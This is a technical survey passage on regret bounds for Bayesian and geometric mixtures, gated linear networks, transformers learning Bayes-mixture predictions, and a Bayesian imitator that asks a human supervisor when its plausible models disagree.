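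An equal-weight average of the four models had a loss of 2.47 nats per token, compared with 3.15 for the best single model. The 2.47 figure may be unreliable because one of the models, GPT-2, uses different tokens from the other three, and the description of the experiment doesn't explain how the tokens were matched. The gain is also much larger than in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), where averaging four independently trained models gave losses 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than training one wider or deeper model.

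Still, both results point to a limitation of Bayesian weights. An average of models can predict better than any one of them because they make different errors, but a Bayes mixture loses this advantage as its weight shifts to one model. Any fixed rule for combining the models is itself a predictor, so one can add it to the list of experts and barely raise the regret bound. Adding the plain average of 1,000 models gives 1,001 experts, and the bound is still 9.97 bits. One could add Tacconelli's confidence rule in the same way. Some ensembles average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which is called geometric mixing and needs a separate analysis.

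### What the bound is worth to an imitator

The guarantee compares the mixture with the best expert, which may itself predict the person poorly. Suppose the new supervisor sends back one report in five at random, and the only two experts always give this a probability of 0.4 and 0.5. The mixture soon settles on 0.4. Over 1,000 decisions, it loses at most one bit more than the better expert, but on average about 132 bits more than a predictor that knew the true probability. An imitator that sampled from the mixture would send back about twice as many reports as the supervisor does. Adding more experts helps only if some of them are closer to 0.2.

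It is also hard to tell how far the best expert is from the person. Anyone can compute the regret against the experts from their predictions, but the distance to the person depends on how unpredictable the person is, which nobody knows. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, had to estimate the equivalent quantity for recent web text, the lowest possible loss. Their main estimate was 0.317 nats per byte, within a range from 0.260 to 0.334.

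Agreement among the experts isn't evidence that they are right, because comparing them can't reveal errors they all share. Ravanbakhsh and Nitchi's analysis with Ngo divides the average model's avoidable loss into a part that comes from disagreement, which combining the models removes, and a part that remains, which includes the shared errors. In the public model families they studied, making the models ten times larger reduced the disagreement by 24% to 37% and the remaining loss by an estimated 42% to 53%. Models that shared more of their training before separating also disagreed less, so 1,000 copies of one language model with slightly different final training may be much less useful than 1,000 independent models.

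The bound limits only the total regret, so all of it can fall on one important decision. Suppose 1,000 models agree on every routine report, so they still have equal weights when the supervisor receives the first report with signs of fraud. One model correctly gives probability 1 to the supervisor calling the police, and the other 999 give probability 1 to the supervisor approving the report. The mixture therefore gives the correct action a probability of 1/1000. Its regret at this step is 9.97 bits, exactly what the bound allows, and it has none afterwards. But an imitator that sampled its action from the mixture would almost certainly approve the report.

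The bound also covers how well the mixture predicts a sequence that someone else produced, and it doesn't guarantee the quality of what the mixture generates. It still holds on text the mixture wrote, but there it only compares how well the mixture and the experts predict that text, without comparing the text to anything a person wrote.

A mixture can even generate text that none of its models would. Suppose two models predict how a person will answer the same yes-or-no question asked twice. One predicts yes both times and the other predicts no both times, whatever the first answer was. If the imitator picks a model at random for each answer, with equal weights, as in the faster sampling method, it will contradict itself half the time. Updating the weights on its own first answer would prevent the contradiction, but only by committing the imitator to a model picked at random.

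## Which regret bounds hold for gated linear networks?

A Bayes mixture of trained predictors tends to put almost all its weight on one of them, even when a combination would fit the person better. Geometric mixing can learn such a combination, and a gated linear network stacks many geometric mixers in layers. Each mixer has its own regret bound, and these bounds guarantee that, with enough data, the network predicts about as well as the best of its input predictors, but not that it predicts nearly as well as the best network of the same shape.

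### Geometric mixing

Suppose m experts give the probabilities p₁ to pₘ that the next bit is a 1. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Geometric mixing multiplies each expert's logit by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum back into a probability:

q = σ(w₁·logit(p₁) + … + wₘ·logit(pₘ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

These weights don't have to be positive or add up to 1. If two experts each give a probability of 0.8, each one's odds are 4 to 1. With weights of 1, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, so the mixture gives about 0.94, whereas a weighted average could only give 0.8. A negative weight reverses an expert's prediction, and if all the weights are zero, the mixture gives 1/2.

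The supervisor sends back one report in five. If one expert always predicts a probability of 0.4 that a report will be sent back and another always predicts 0.5, a Bayes mixture of the two can't predict less than 0.4. A geometric mixture with a weight of 3.42 on the first expert predicts 0.2, the correct probability.

In a geometric mixture, a single expert can also push an outcome's probability close to zero. If one expert gives an action a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.0001, a plain average is about 0.25, but a geometric mixture with weights of 1/2 gives about 0.01. This could help an imitator if the person would never take the action, but if the second expert is wrong, the imitator will take the action far too rarely.

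### Origins in data compression

Geometric mixing comes from PAQ, a family of compression programs that Matthew Mahoney started in 2002. His earlier compressor, described in *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks* (Mahoney, 2000), predicted text one bit at a time with a neural network and was fast enough to be practical. PAQ combined the predictions of many models. The version described in Mahoney (2005) took a weighted average of them and adjusted the weights after each bit to favor the most accurate models. According to *The PAQ Data Compression Programs*, version 7 and its successors instead use a neural network that mixes logits.

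The method worked well for years before anyone proved a guarantee for it. *Linear and Geometric Mixtures* (Mattern, 2013) extended it to alphabets of any size and proved the first bounds for the PAQ7 update rule. For a sequence of n symbols, a suitable step size keeps the regret against the best fixed weights below a constant times √n. If the best weights change between parts of the sequence, the bound grows in proportion to the number of parts.

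Mattern analyzed a single mixer, but PAQ's successors connect many. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (Veness, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the whole network and shows that PAQ's mixing networks are a special case of a more general design.

### How the network predicts and learns

A gated linear network receives side information at each step, such as the length of a report and the experience of its author. It works as follows:

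1. A base layer supplies the first probabilities. They can come from any models, or they can simply be the input features rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Each neuron in the next layer mixes all the predictions from the layer below. The neuron stores several weight vectors, and a gating function of the side information selects one of them. Nobody trains the gating function, which stays fixed from the start.
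3. Further layers do the same, and the single neuron in the last layer gives the network's prediction.
4. When the true bit arrives, every neuron adjusts its selected weight vector to reduce its own log loss.

A common gate, the half-space gate, checks whether a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. Designers usually draw the weights in this sum at random. A neuron with four half-space gates has 2⁴ = 16 weight vectors, one for each combination of gate outputs.

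Every neuron in a gated linear network predicts the final target, so no error signal has to travel between layers. In an ordinary network, the inner neurons compute intermediate features, and backpropagation calculates how each should change to improve the final output.

The gates also make the layers useful. Each layer takes the logits of the probabilities that the previous layer computed with σ, which undoes σ. With fixed weights, the whole network would therefore be equivalent to a single geometric mixer.

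### The loss of one neuron

Let x be the true bit and q the neuron's prediction. The loss in nats is −ln q if x = 1 and −ln(1 − q) if x = 0. Its derivative with respect to the weight wᵢ is (q − x)·logit(pᵢ), so gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight to

wᵢ − η·(q − x)·logit(pᵢ).

The neuron then clips the result to lie between −b and b.

The loss is convex in the neuron's weights because its second derivative in any direction v is q(1 − q)(v₁·logit(p₁) + … + vₘ·logit(pₘ))², which is never negative. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one.

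Suppose a neuron predicts whether the supervisor will send back a report. It has one weight vector for long reports and one for short reports, and both start at (0.5, 0.5). A long report arrives, and the neuron's two inputs give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 that the supervisor will send it back.

1. The logits are 1.386 and −0.405.
2. Their weighted sum is 0.490, so the neuron predicts σ(0.490) = 0.620.
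3. The supervisor sends the report back, so x = 1 and q − x = −0.380.
4. With η = 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.5·0.380·1.386 = 0.263 and the second falls by 0.077. The new weights are 0.763 and 0.423.

With the same inputs, the neuron would now predict 0.708, and its loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.50 bits. The weights for short reports haven't changed.

### The regret bound for one neuron

Martin Zinkevich proved in 2003 that gradient descent on convex losses has a regret of at most (3/2)·D·G·√n after n steps, if the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√t. D is the largest distance between two permitted weight vectors, and G is the largest possible length of the gradient. For a neuron with K inputs, D is 2b√K. If the network clips every probability to lie between ε and 1 − ε, G is at most √K·ln(1/ε). Dividing the steps among C weight vectors multiplies the bound by at most √C, so

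regret ≤ 3·b·K·√(C·n)·ln(1/ε) nats.

The bound holds on every sequence and is relative to the best set of C weight vectors kept fixed for the whole sequence, given the inputs the neuron received.

The bound is too weak to be useful for short records. With two inputs, two weight vectors, b = 1 and ε = 0.01, it allows 1,236 nats of regret after 1,000 steps. A neuron whose weights stayed at zero would always predict 1/2 and lose only 693 nats. After a million steps, the bound is a more useful 0.04 nats per step. But with 1,500 inputs, 64 weight vectors and weights of up to 200, the bound stays above the loss from always predicting 1/2 for about 2×10¹⁵ steps.

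A slower update rule, Online Newton Step, has regret that grows only as log n, but its bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of inputs and is about 9,800 in the small example.

A geometric mixer's regret is measured against a richer set of predictors than a Bayes mixture's, but its bound keeps growing with the number of decisions. For two experts that always predict 0.4 and 0.5, with weights between −4 and 4, the geometric mixer's regret against the true probability is at most about 9.9·√n bits after n decisions. The Bayes mixture loses on average about 0.132 bits more per decision than the true probability, so geometric mixing has the better guarantee only after about 5,700 decisions. Someone who doesn't know how long the record will be can average the two methods by Bayes' rule, which adds at most one bit to the loss of the better method.

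Clipping also affects an imitator. With ε = 0.01, the network gives a probability of at least 1% to an action the person never takes, so an imitator that samples from it 100 times has at least a 63% chance of taking that action at least once. Lowering ε to one in a million makes this rare and only triples the regret bound for gradient descent.

### From one neuron to the whole network

A neuron with a weight of 1 on one input and 0 on the others copies that input. Since the permitted weights include this choice, each neuron's total loss exceeds that of the best neuron in the layer below by at most its regret bound. Adding these bounds across layers shows that the final neuron predicts nearly as well as the best base model in the long run.

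Lower layers often predict better at first, because the higher layers' inputs are still changing. Veness and colleagues therefore mix all the neurons' predictions with the switching method they had used for context trees. With 3,001 neurons and 60,000 examples, the regret against the best sequence of neurons that switches three times is at most about 110 bits. In a small test with six layers, most of the weight moved from a neuron in the third layer to one in the fourth, then the fifth and finally the top layer.

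None of these bounds compares the network with the best weights for all neurons together. Veness and colleagues give an example where the difference between the two is as large as it can be. In an equivalent example, the supervisor sends back long reports from new employees and short reports from experienced ones, and approves the rest. All four combinations of length and experience are equally common, and each neuron's gate depends on only one of the two.

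Neither length nor experience alone predicts the decision. Every neuron therefore learns to predict 1/2, and the network loses one bit per decision forever. Yet each neuron has almost no regret, because no mixture of inputs that are all 1/2 can do better.

Yet some weights would make the network's predictions almost perfect. One neuron could give a high probability for long reports and a low one for short reports. A neuron above it could keep this prediction for new employees and reverse it for experienced ones. But the first neuron would be wrong about every report from an experienced employee, so its updates would move its weights away from these values. A gate that looks at both features would solve this particular problem, if the designer knew to include it.

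### The universality theorem

Veness and colleagues prove that a large enough network can avoid such failures. Its predictions approach the true probabilities under these conditions:

- Each step's side information comes independently from one fixed distribution, and the probability of a 1 depends only on that side information. A version of the theorem allows the side information to follow a well-behaved Markov chain, if the weights also change slowly enough.
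- The gates are rich enough to distinguish any two probability functions. The set of all half-spaces with rational coefficients is sufficient if the distribution of the side information has a density.
- Every neuron uses a learning method whose average regret goes to zero, and its permitted weights include copying any input and making small corrections up or down.
- The amount of data and the number of layers both go to infinity.

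The proof relies on each layer correcting errors left by the one before. Suppose a neuron's predictions are too low on average on one side of a gate. A neuron in the next layer that uses this gate can raise them on that side, which reduces the expected loss by at least an amount proportional to the squared average error. Because the loss can't fall below zero, these errors must shrink toward zero in higher layers. If they vanish for every gate in a rich enough set, the predictions must be correct almost everywhere.

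The universality theorem for gated linear networks shows that the learning method finds good weights, whereas such theorems for ordinary networks usually show only that good weights exist. It doesn't specify how much data or how many layers this takes. *Gated Linear Networks* (Veness, Lattimore and colleagues, 2019) sketches an argument that a network with L layers should need on the order of L/ε² steps to come within ε of the best approximation that its neurons can learn separately, but leaves the proof to future work.

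The theorem's first condition is also hard for an imitator to meet, because the side information has to include the past if the person's choices depend on it. The theorem doesn't cover new situations that the imitator's actions create.

### Gated regret in rectifier networks

*Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (Balduzzi, 2016) proves a similar bound for rectifier networks, which learn by backpropagation. A rectifier unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. When it outputs 0, the unit is inactive and its weights don't change. When it is active, the network's loss is convex in that unit's weights if all other weights are fixed.

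Gated regret counts only the rounds on which a unit was active. It compares the network's loss on those rounds with the loss under the best fixed weights for that unit. For gradient descent, Balduzzi bounds the average gated regret by

(3/2)·D·G·B/√T,

where T is the number of active rounds, D and G limit the unit's weights and inputs, and B limits the error signal it receives. He concludes that the network converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero or doesn't exist.

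A critical point can be a bad solution. If every inner unit is inactive on every report, the network gives the same prediction each time and its units have no gated regret, even if other weights would predict the supervisor perfectly. Balduzzi acknowledges that a permanently inactive unit trivially has no gated regret, but argues that units don't control when they are active and that the problem is mild in practice.

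Gated regret evaluates a unit's alternative weights only on the rounds when the unit was active under its original weights, even though different weights would make it active on different rounds. It also keeps the other units fixed, so it misses any improvement that requires several units to change together.

A gated linear network avoids the first two problems. Its gates don't depend on the weights, and every neuron predicts at every step, so the regret covers all the data. A neuron also can't have low regret while predicting much worse than its inputs. But the network still has the third problem, as the supervisor example shows.

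### Experiments

Most of the tests used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In 2017, Veness and colleagues trained ten networks, one for each digit, with 3,001 neurons per network and 64 weight vectors per neuron. After one pass through the training images, the networks classified 98.3% of the test images correctly when they kept learning during the test and 98.1% when their weights were frozen. Without a preprocessing step that straightens slanted digits, accuracy was 96.9%.

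Gated linear networks also predicted black-and-white digit images one pixel at a time, with a separate network for each of the 784 pixels. The average loss was 79.0 nats per image, which matched the best models that gave exact probabilities and had trained on the data many times. The networks kept learning during that test, and with frozen weights the loss was 80.74 nats (Veness et al., 2019). Hand-designed gates and up to 600 simple base models per pixel also helped the networks.

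The 2019 experiments tested whether the networks forget earlier tasks as they learn new ones. Each of the eight tasks shuffled the pixels of the digits in a different way. After one pass through each task, the gated linear network remembered earlier tasks better than an ordinary network did, even when the ordinary network used elastic weight consolidation, a method designed to prevent forgetting. With ten passes, elastic weight consolidation did better. An imitator could use this kind of memory when the person it imitates returns to a type of work after months of doing something else.

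In *Gaussian Gated Linear Networks* (2020), Budden, Marblestone and colleagues extended the design from bits to real numbers and reported competitive or state-of-the-art results on several regression benchmarks. More recent work seems to have moved to related designs. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) studies a network whose gates have their own weights, and *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses another kind of gated linear network to explain how rectifier networks learn.

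### Why not language?

Compressors in the PAQ family use gated linear networks on text, but only to combine the predictions of many other models. No one seems to have published a test of a large gated linear network that learns language from raw text, so nobody has measured how its loss falls with size or how it compares with a transformer, the usual design for language models.

Some limitations are clear from the design. Veness and colleagues state that it gives up learned features to learn quickly, and they give an example in which neurons fail to cooperate. The design also needs many weights. The ten classifiers used for digits in 2017 have about 2.2 billion weights in total, although classifying an image uses only 34 million of them. Predicting one bit at a time is less of an obstacle, since a byte needs only eight binary predictions.

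We can only guess whether these limitations explain the lack of large language experiments. Researchers may have preferred transformers because they already worked. The most plausible technical reason is that random half-spaces give similar weights to inputs with similar features. When inputs look different, this keeps new tasks from overwriting what the network learned on old ones. But two sentences with the same meaning can also look very different as strings of characters, and the network would then learn about each almost separately. One way to test this would be to gate on the internal features of a trained language model. The regret bound for each neuron would still hold, because it allows any fixed gating function.

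## Can a neural network learn to make a Bayes mixture's predictions?

Ordinary neural networks such as transformers lack the regret bound that each neuron of a gated linear network has, but training them to minimize log loss on sequences from many sources pushes their predictions toward those of the Bayes mixture over these sources. In experiments with simple sources, the networks' predictions were very close to the mixture's on average, but such a network can predict an unusual source badly.

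### Why minimizing log loss leads to the mixture

Suppose half of all supervisors reject one report in five, the other half reject four in five, and every decision is independent of the others. A network trains on the records of many supervisors, which aren't labeled lenient or strict. Among records that start with two rejections, 94% come from strict supervisors, and 76.5% continue with a third rejection. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals this frequency, so the network learns to predict 0.765. A Bayes mixture that starts with equal weights on the two types of supervisor gives the same probability, (0.8³ + 0.2³)/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.765.

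Li and Teng state the general rule. If ξ is the mixture and ρ is the network, then

average log loss of ρ = entropy of ξ + KL divergence from ξ to ρ.

The entropy is the same for every network, and the KL divergence is zero only if ρ and ξ assign the same probability to every sequence that can occur. The divergence that remains after training, η, is how far the network's average loss exceeds the minimum, in bits per sequence.

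The network's weights stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new supervisor only through the decisions it has read so far. Researchers call this in-context learning. Each prediction takes one pass through the network, however many models the mixture contains.

η stays above zero if the network is too small to represent the mixture, if the training algorithm doesn't find the right weights, or if there are too few training sequences. With limited data, the expected value of η can even be infinite, because a network may give zero probability to something that never occurred in training. Li and Teng show that squared error behaves better. The part of it due to limited data shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences, at a rate that depends on the sources.

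### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this idea to Solomonoff's M in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). No algorithm can compute M(x) for a given string x, but running a universal machine on random bits draws a string from M. To keep each run finite, they gave the machine 200 memory cells and stopped it after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. The networks were therefore learning a mixture over programs that run quickly and need little memory. As the limits grow, this mixture approaches M.

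Sampling avoids running every short program, but it rarely draws any particular long one. Each network trained on about 64 million sequences. A program that takes 40 random bits to specify turns up about once in a trillion samples, so the training data would almost certainly not include it. The network would have to predict that program's output from what it had learned on other programs.

Most random programs also print nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore changed the distribution of programs, which gave them 137 times as many interesting ones. They prove that the resulting mixture is still universal if every program keeps a positive probability and the distribution meets two mild technical conditions.

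The networks were transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The clearest comparison used a separate set of networks trained on sequences from random context trees, for which context tree weighting (CTW) is the exact Bayes mixture. On new sequences of 256 symbols, the same length as in training, the largest transformer matched CTW, and the largest LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, came close. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. CTW doesn't have this weakness, because its regret bound holds at every length. An imitator built from a transformer would need training sequences at least as long as the records it must continue.

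Nobody can compute the ideal loss for the random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead compared the networks with an upper bound based on the length of the program behind each sequence, and every network had a lower loss than this bound. This doesn't show how close the networks came to the mixture, because many other programs may print the same sequence, and each one adds to the probability the mixture gives that sequence. Training on random programs also slightly improved transformers' performance on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string.

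In 2026, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues published a follow-up, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. According to Li and Teng, it says that networks trained in the same way learn to compress data by approximating Bayesian prediction over the processes that generate the data. It also identifies the effect of imperfect training as an important open problem.

### What transformers learn on Markov data

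A large enough transformer can carry out the CTW recursion to any desired accuracy, for a fixed depth D and sequences up to a fixed length. One layer copies the last D symbols to every position, and the next counts how often each symbol followed each context. The rest of the network can approximate any continuous function, so it can combine the counts, starting with the longest contexts. But a network built this way needs a counter for every context, and training may not find suitable weights.

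D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, describe a much smaller circuit that training does find. It predicts Markov chains of a fixed order k and consists of two layers of attention, the operation with which a transformer collects information from earlier positions:

1. The first layer copies the previous k symbols to every position.
2. The second layer compares the latest k symbols with the k symbols before each earlier position. A match i symbols back multiplies that position's weight by exp(βᵢ), where training sets the values β₁ to βₖ.
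3. The prediction is the weighted average of the symbols at those earlier positions.

Suppose k = 2, both β values are 2, and a supervisor has just made two particular decisions in a row. The same two decisions appear together three times earlier in the supervisor's record, and a rejection followed each time. In ten other places, one of the two decisions matched, and a rejection followed in two of them. In 20 places neither matched, and a rejection followed in four. Counting only exact matches would give a rejection probability of 1. The circuit gives each full match a weight of 54.6, each half match 7.4 and each mismatch 1, so it predicts a probability of 0.71.

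If every sequence starts with a special marker, the circuit can also add a constant to each count, much as the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator in CTW adds ½. D'Angelo and colleagues found the predicted attention patterns in trained transformers. When each context had its own independent probabilities, transformers with the marker matched the Bayes-optimal predictor.

Unlike CTW, this circuit can ignore symbols in the middle of the context. To predict supervisors who usually repeat the decision they made ten reports ago, it needs only a large β₁₀ and small values elsewhere, while CTW needs a separate context for every pattern of ten decisions. But CTW shifts weight toward the context lengths that have predicted the current sequence well, whereas the circuit uses the same β values for every sequence.

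Trained transformers can nevertheless adapt the context length to the sequence. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) trained them on a mixture of chains that depend on the last symbol and chains that depend on the last three. Any one-symbol chain is a special case of a three-symbol chain, so both explanations fit its data. The transformers used one-symbol statistics for the one-symbol chains and three-symbol statistics only for the others. A Bayes mixture also gives more weight to the shorter memory when both fit, because the longer one has more probabilities to estimate. With three possible symbols, those probabilities cover 27 contexts instead of three.

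The most precise measurements come from Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*. They compared transformers with the exact Bayes mixture on Markov sources whose contexts share some structure. In one family, every token stands for a pair of independent parts, one with two possible values and one with eight. A hidden table, drawn anew for each sequence, assigns 16 labels to the pairs, so a good predictor has to work out which labels belong together. The table gives the extra loss per token, compared with knowing the source, after 1,024 tokens:

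| Predictor | Extra loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Bayes mixture that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers, two training runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayes mixture that knows about the pairs | 0.038 |

The small transformers did no better than a predictor that ignores the hidden structure, and the large ones nearly matched the ideal.

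Feder and Urbanke also tested transformers on sources outside the training family. In training, each token was a pair of independent parts with a known table. For the test, they shuffled the labels, so the parts the network had learned to recognize were no longer independent. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayes mixture's loss was 2.299 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source, and the transformer's was 2.309 higher. The network had learned to reproduce the mixture's errors too. If a person is unlike every source in the training data, more training on those data won't make the network predict that person well.

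### Do language models approximate Solomonoff prediction?

Language models also minimize log loss on sequences from many sources, and some researchers conclude that they approximate Solomonoff prediction. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make the most explicit case:

1. Use the model and arithmetic coding to compress a text x. The lower the model's loss on x, the shorter the code.
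2. Combine the code with the number of tokens to decode and a random seed. On a universal machine that has the language model built in, this is a program that prints x and then a continuation.
3. Add up 2^(−length) over the programs for all possible seeds, and call the total M̄(x). These are some of the programs that count toward M(x), so M̄(x) is at most M(x).

A lower loss on x makes M̄(x) larger and so closer to M(x). Wan and Mei also show that, for long texts, M̄'s predictions are approximately the language model's own next-token probabilities.

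The inequality is correct, but the same construction works for any computable predictor, so it shows little about language models in particular. If the predictor gives every symbol a probability of 1/2, M̄ gives 1,000 alternating 0s and 1s a probability below 2^(−1000), while M gives them a far higher probability because a short program prints them. Wan and Mei argue that M̄ is close to M for a well-trained model, but they don't bound the difference. No such bound can hold for all sequences, because a language model is computable, so its loss keeps growing on its diagonal sequence while M's loss stays bounded.

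Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), however, argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that training on log loss doesn't by itself produce a Solomonoff predictor. Minimizing log loss drives a network toward the distribution of its training data, and nothing in the loss gives shorter programs more weight. In DeepMind's experiment, that weighting came from the machine that generated the data. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could still learn to act like a Solomonoff predictor, and they regard Wan and Mei's construction as complementary to their argument.

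They also tested 26 versions of openly available language models on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and compared the models' loss with that of the KT estimator. A mixture that gives KT a weight of 0.1 can lose at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits more than KT on any sequence. After 24 digits, every model had exceeded this limit on its worst sequence, the best model by about one bit. The median model was 36.5 bits behind KT and the worst was 128 bits behind.

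These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because a Solomonoff predictor doesn't have to give KT a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 1/8192, it could fall 13 bits behind. Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit stayed between about 7 and 13 bits behind KT, as such a mixture might. Three others kept falling further behind, which is better evidence against a fixed bound, although 256 digits can't show that the losses would grow forever. The researchers also had to discard the probability the models gave to anything except the three digits, which was up to 83% for one model.

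They also tested whether any mixture over 177,591 simple programs could produce the models' predictions. No mixture could in 80 of 91 cases. But Solomonoff's M would fail this test too, because it gives some probability to continuations that none of those programs would print.

Learning their weights from human text may help language models imitate people. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that such text matches the tasks people care about, whereas a universal machine need not give those tasks a high probability.

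### How badly a nearly perfect copy can fail

η measures the average loss over all training sequences, so it can hide a large loss on a rare source. Suppose a source has a prior weight of 2^(−20), which means that it produces about one training sequence in a million. If η is 0.01 bits and the entire excess falls on this source, the network loses about 10,486 bits more than the mixture whenever it meets the source, and nothing on all the others.

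Li and Teng prove a limit on this effect. For a source of weight w, the total expected squared error of the network is at most

1.097·(log₂(1/w) + η/w).

With w = 2^(−20) and η = 0.01, this is about 11,520, compared with 13.9 for the exact mixture. Another of their theorems improves the limit to

ln 2·(√log₂(1/w) + √(η/w))²,

which is about 7,900. Since the squared error at one step is never more than 2, even the better bound is uninformative for records shorter than about 4,000 decisions.

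The η/w term is unavoidable, which Li and Teng show by constructing a predictor that makes large errors on one source. Suppose a source always prints the same sequence, and the mixture gives its opening symbols a probability of 2^(−20). The predictor copies the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it gives each of the next 10,485 symbols of the sequence a probability of 1/2. This adds at most 0.01 bits to its average loss, because the mixture rarely produces this opening. But when the source does appear, each of these predictions adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of about 5,240. For the universal mixture, they prove that infinitely many sources allow errors of order η/w. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they say they checked and revised.

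The excess squared error, averaged over sources by their prior weights, is at most η ln 2, or 0.007 in the example. A network can therefore score almost perfectly on a benchmark that covers many sources and still fail on one of them.

Nobody has shown that training concentrates errors as badly as the constructed predictor does, but a network of limited size gains little from learning a source that appears once in a million sequences. Li and Teng cite earlier studies in which training a small model to copy a larger one improved average performance but worsened it for underrepresented groups.

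An η of 0.01 bits is also optimistic, since η is the total gap over the whole sequence. In Feder and Urbanke's experiment with hidden pairs, the large transformers were still about 0.002 bits per token behind the ideal after 1,024 tokens. If the gap were the same at every token, η would be about 2 bits, 200 times the value in the example.

### Is one person a rare source?

For a network trained on random programs, any particular person is an extremely rare source. Even if a description of the person took only 100 bits, the term η/w would be about 10²⁸ with η = 0.01, which would make the guarantee worthless.

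For a network trained on human text, the answer depends on whether "the source" means one individual or a group of similar people. One writer among a million has a weight of about one in a million, which is the case worked out above. But Li and Teng also prove a bound for groups, which depends on how common the group is, even if each member is rare. If supervisors make up a thousandth of the training data and η is 0.01, the network's squared error, averaged over supervisors, is at most about 28 higher than that of the exact mixture over supervisors.

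The network can therefore learn from other people whatever the person has in common with them. It may not learn habits that few others share, such as always sending back one kind of report, which only this supervisor does. Errors in predicting such habits hardly affect the average loss, so a low average loss is no evidence that the network predicts them well. If it hasn't learned them, an imitator that samples from the network would behave like a typical supervisor in the cases where this one is unusual.

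One partial safeguard is to mix the network with a predictor that has its own guarantee. On any record, the total log loss of an equal Bayes mixture of the network and CTW is at most one bit higher than CTW's, however badly the network predicts. This helps only with habits that a small context tree can express.

Li and Teng propose two changes to the training. If the data come with categories, such as occupations, developers can limit the excess loss in each category separately, so that a rare category is no longer at a disadvantage. They can also minimize the average square of each sequence's log loss, which penalizes rare but very large losses more heavily. With this objective, the term η/w in the bound becomes √(η/w), where η is now the excess in the new objective, but the bound also gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

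The most direct remedy is to raise the person's weight. If half of the sequences in a further round of training come from the person and η is again 0.01, Li and Teng's bound on the total squared error falls from about 7,900 to 0.9. But reaching such a small η on the new data would require many independent records of the person's behavior, each as long as the one to be predicted, and someone who has been in the job for ten years has produced only one ten-year record.

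## How often must a Bayesian imitator ask the human?

A neural network that hasn't learned one of a person's unusual habits gives no warning when the habit matters, and neither does a Bayes mixture whose weight is on the wrong models. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed compares the plausible models of the person and asks the person to choose the action more often when those models disagree more. If one of its models is exactly right, the imitator will probably never take an action that the person would never take, and it will ask less often over time. The proven limit on the number of questions is far too high to be useful, although the imitator asked few questions in a small test.

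### How the imitator decides when to ask

Each step has four parts:

1. The imitator updates the posterior weight of every policy in its class by Bayes' rule, using only the choices that the person made.
2. It ranks the policies by weight. A policy belongs to the top set if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all policies ranked above it. The top set never has more than 1/α members.
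3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to that action. It takes the action with this probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the query probability θ, it asks the person to choose the action.

Suppose α is 0.1 and four policies have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04. The second policy is in the top set because its weight is a third of the 0.90 that the first two have combined. The third has about 6% of the 0.96 that the first three have combined, so it is excluded, and so is the fourth. If the two remaining policies give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 that the supervisor will send back a report, the imitator sends the report back with probability 0.2, approves it with probability 0.5 and asks with probability 0.3.

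If 0.2 is correct, the report goes back with a total probability of 0.2 + 0.3·0.2 = 0.26, which is 1.3 times the supervisor's own probability. In general, if the true policy is in the top set, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the person chose. This is because the lowest probability in the set can't exceed the true one, and asking the person adds at most θ times the true one.

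This rule handles the report with signs of fraud, where one of 1,000 equally weighted models was certain of the right action and the other 999 were certain of the wrong one. If α is at most 1/1000, all 1,000 models are in the top set. For each action, the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns is then zero, so the imitator is certain to ask.

### The five theorems

All five theorems assume realizability, so the person's true policy must be in the class. Let w be its prior weight, |A| the number of possible actions, and

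C = |A|·α^(−3)·(24/w + 12).

Let E be the event that the true policy is in the top set at every step. Cohen and colleagues prove the following:

1. The expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most C, so the query probability goes to zero.
2. E has a probability of at least 1 − α/w.
3. If α < w and E holds, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the person's. At each step, add up the differences between the two over all actions and cube the total. The expected sum of these cubes over all steps is at most C/(1 − α/w).
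4. If α < w and E holds, the KL divergence from what happens under the imitator to what would happen under the person is at most C^(1/3)·t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w) nats over t steps. The divergence per step therefore goes to zero.
5. Take any event that has probability p over t steps when the person makes every choice, and let y = t²·C/(27p). The probability that the event happens under the imitator while E holds is at most t²·C/(ln y − 3·ln ln(1 + y^(1/3)))³.

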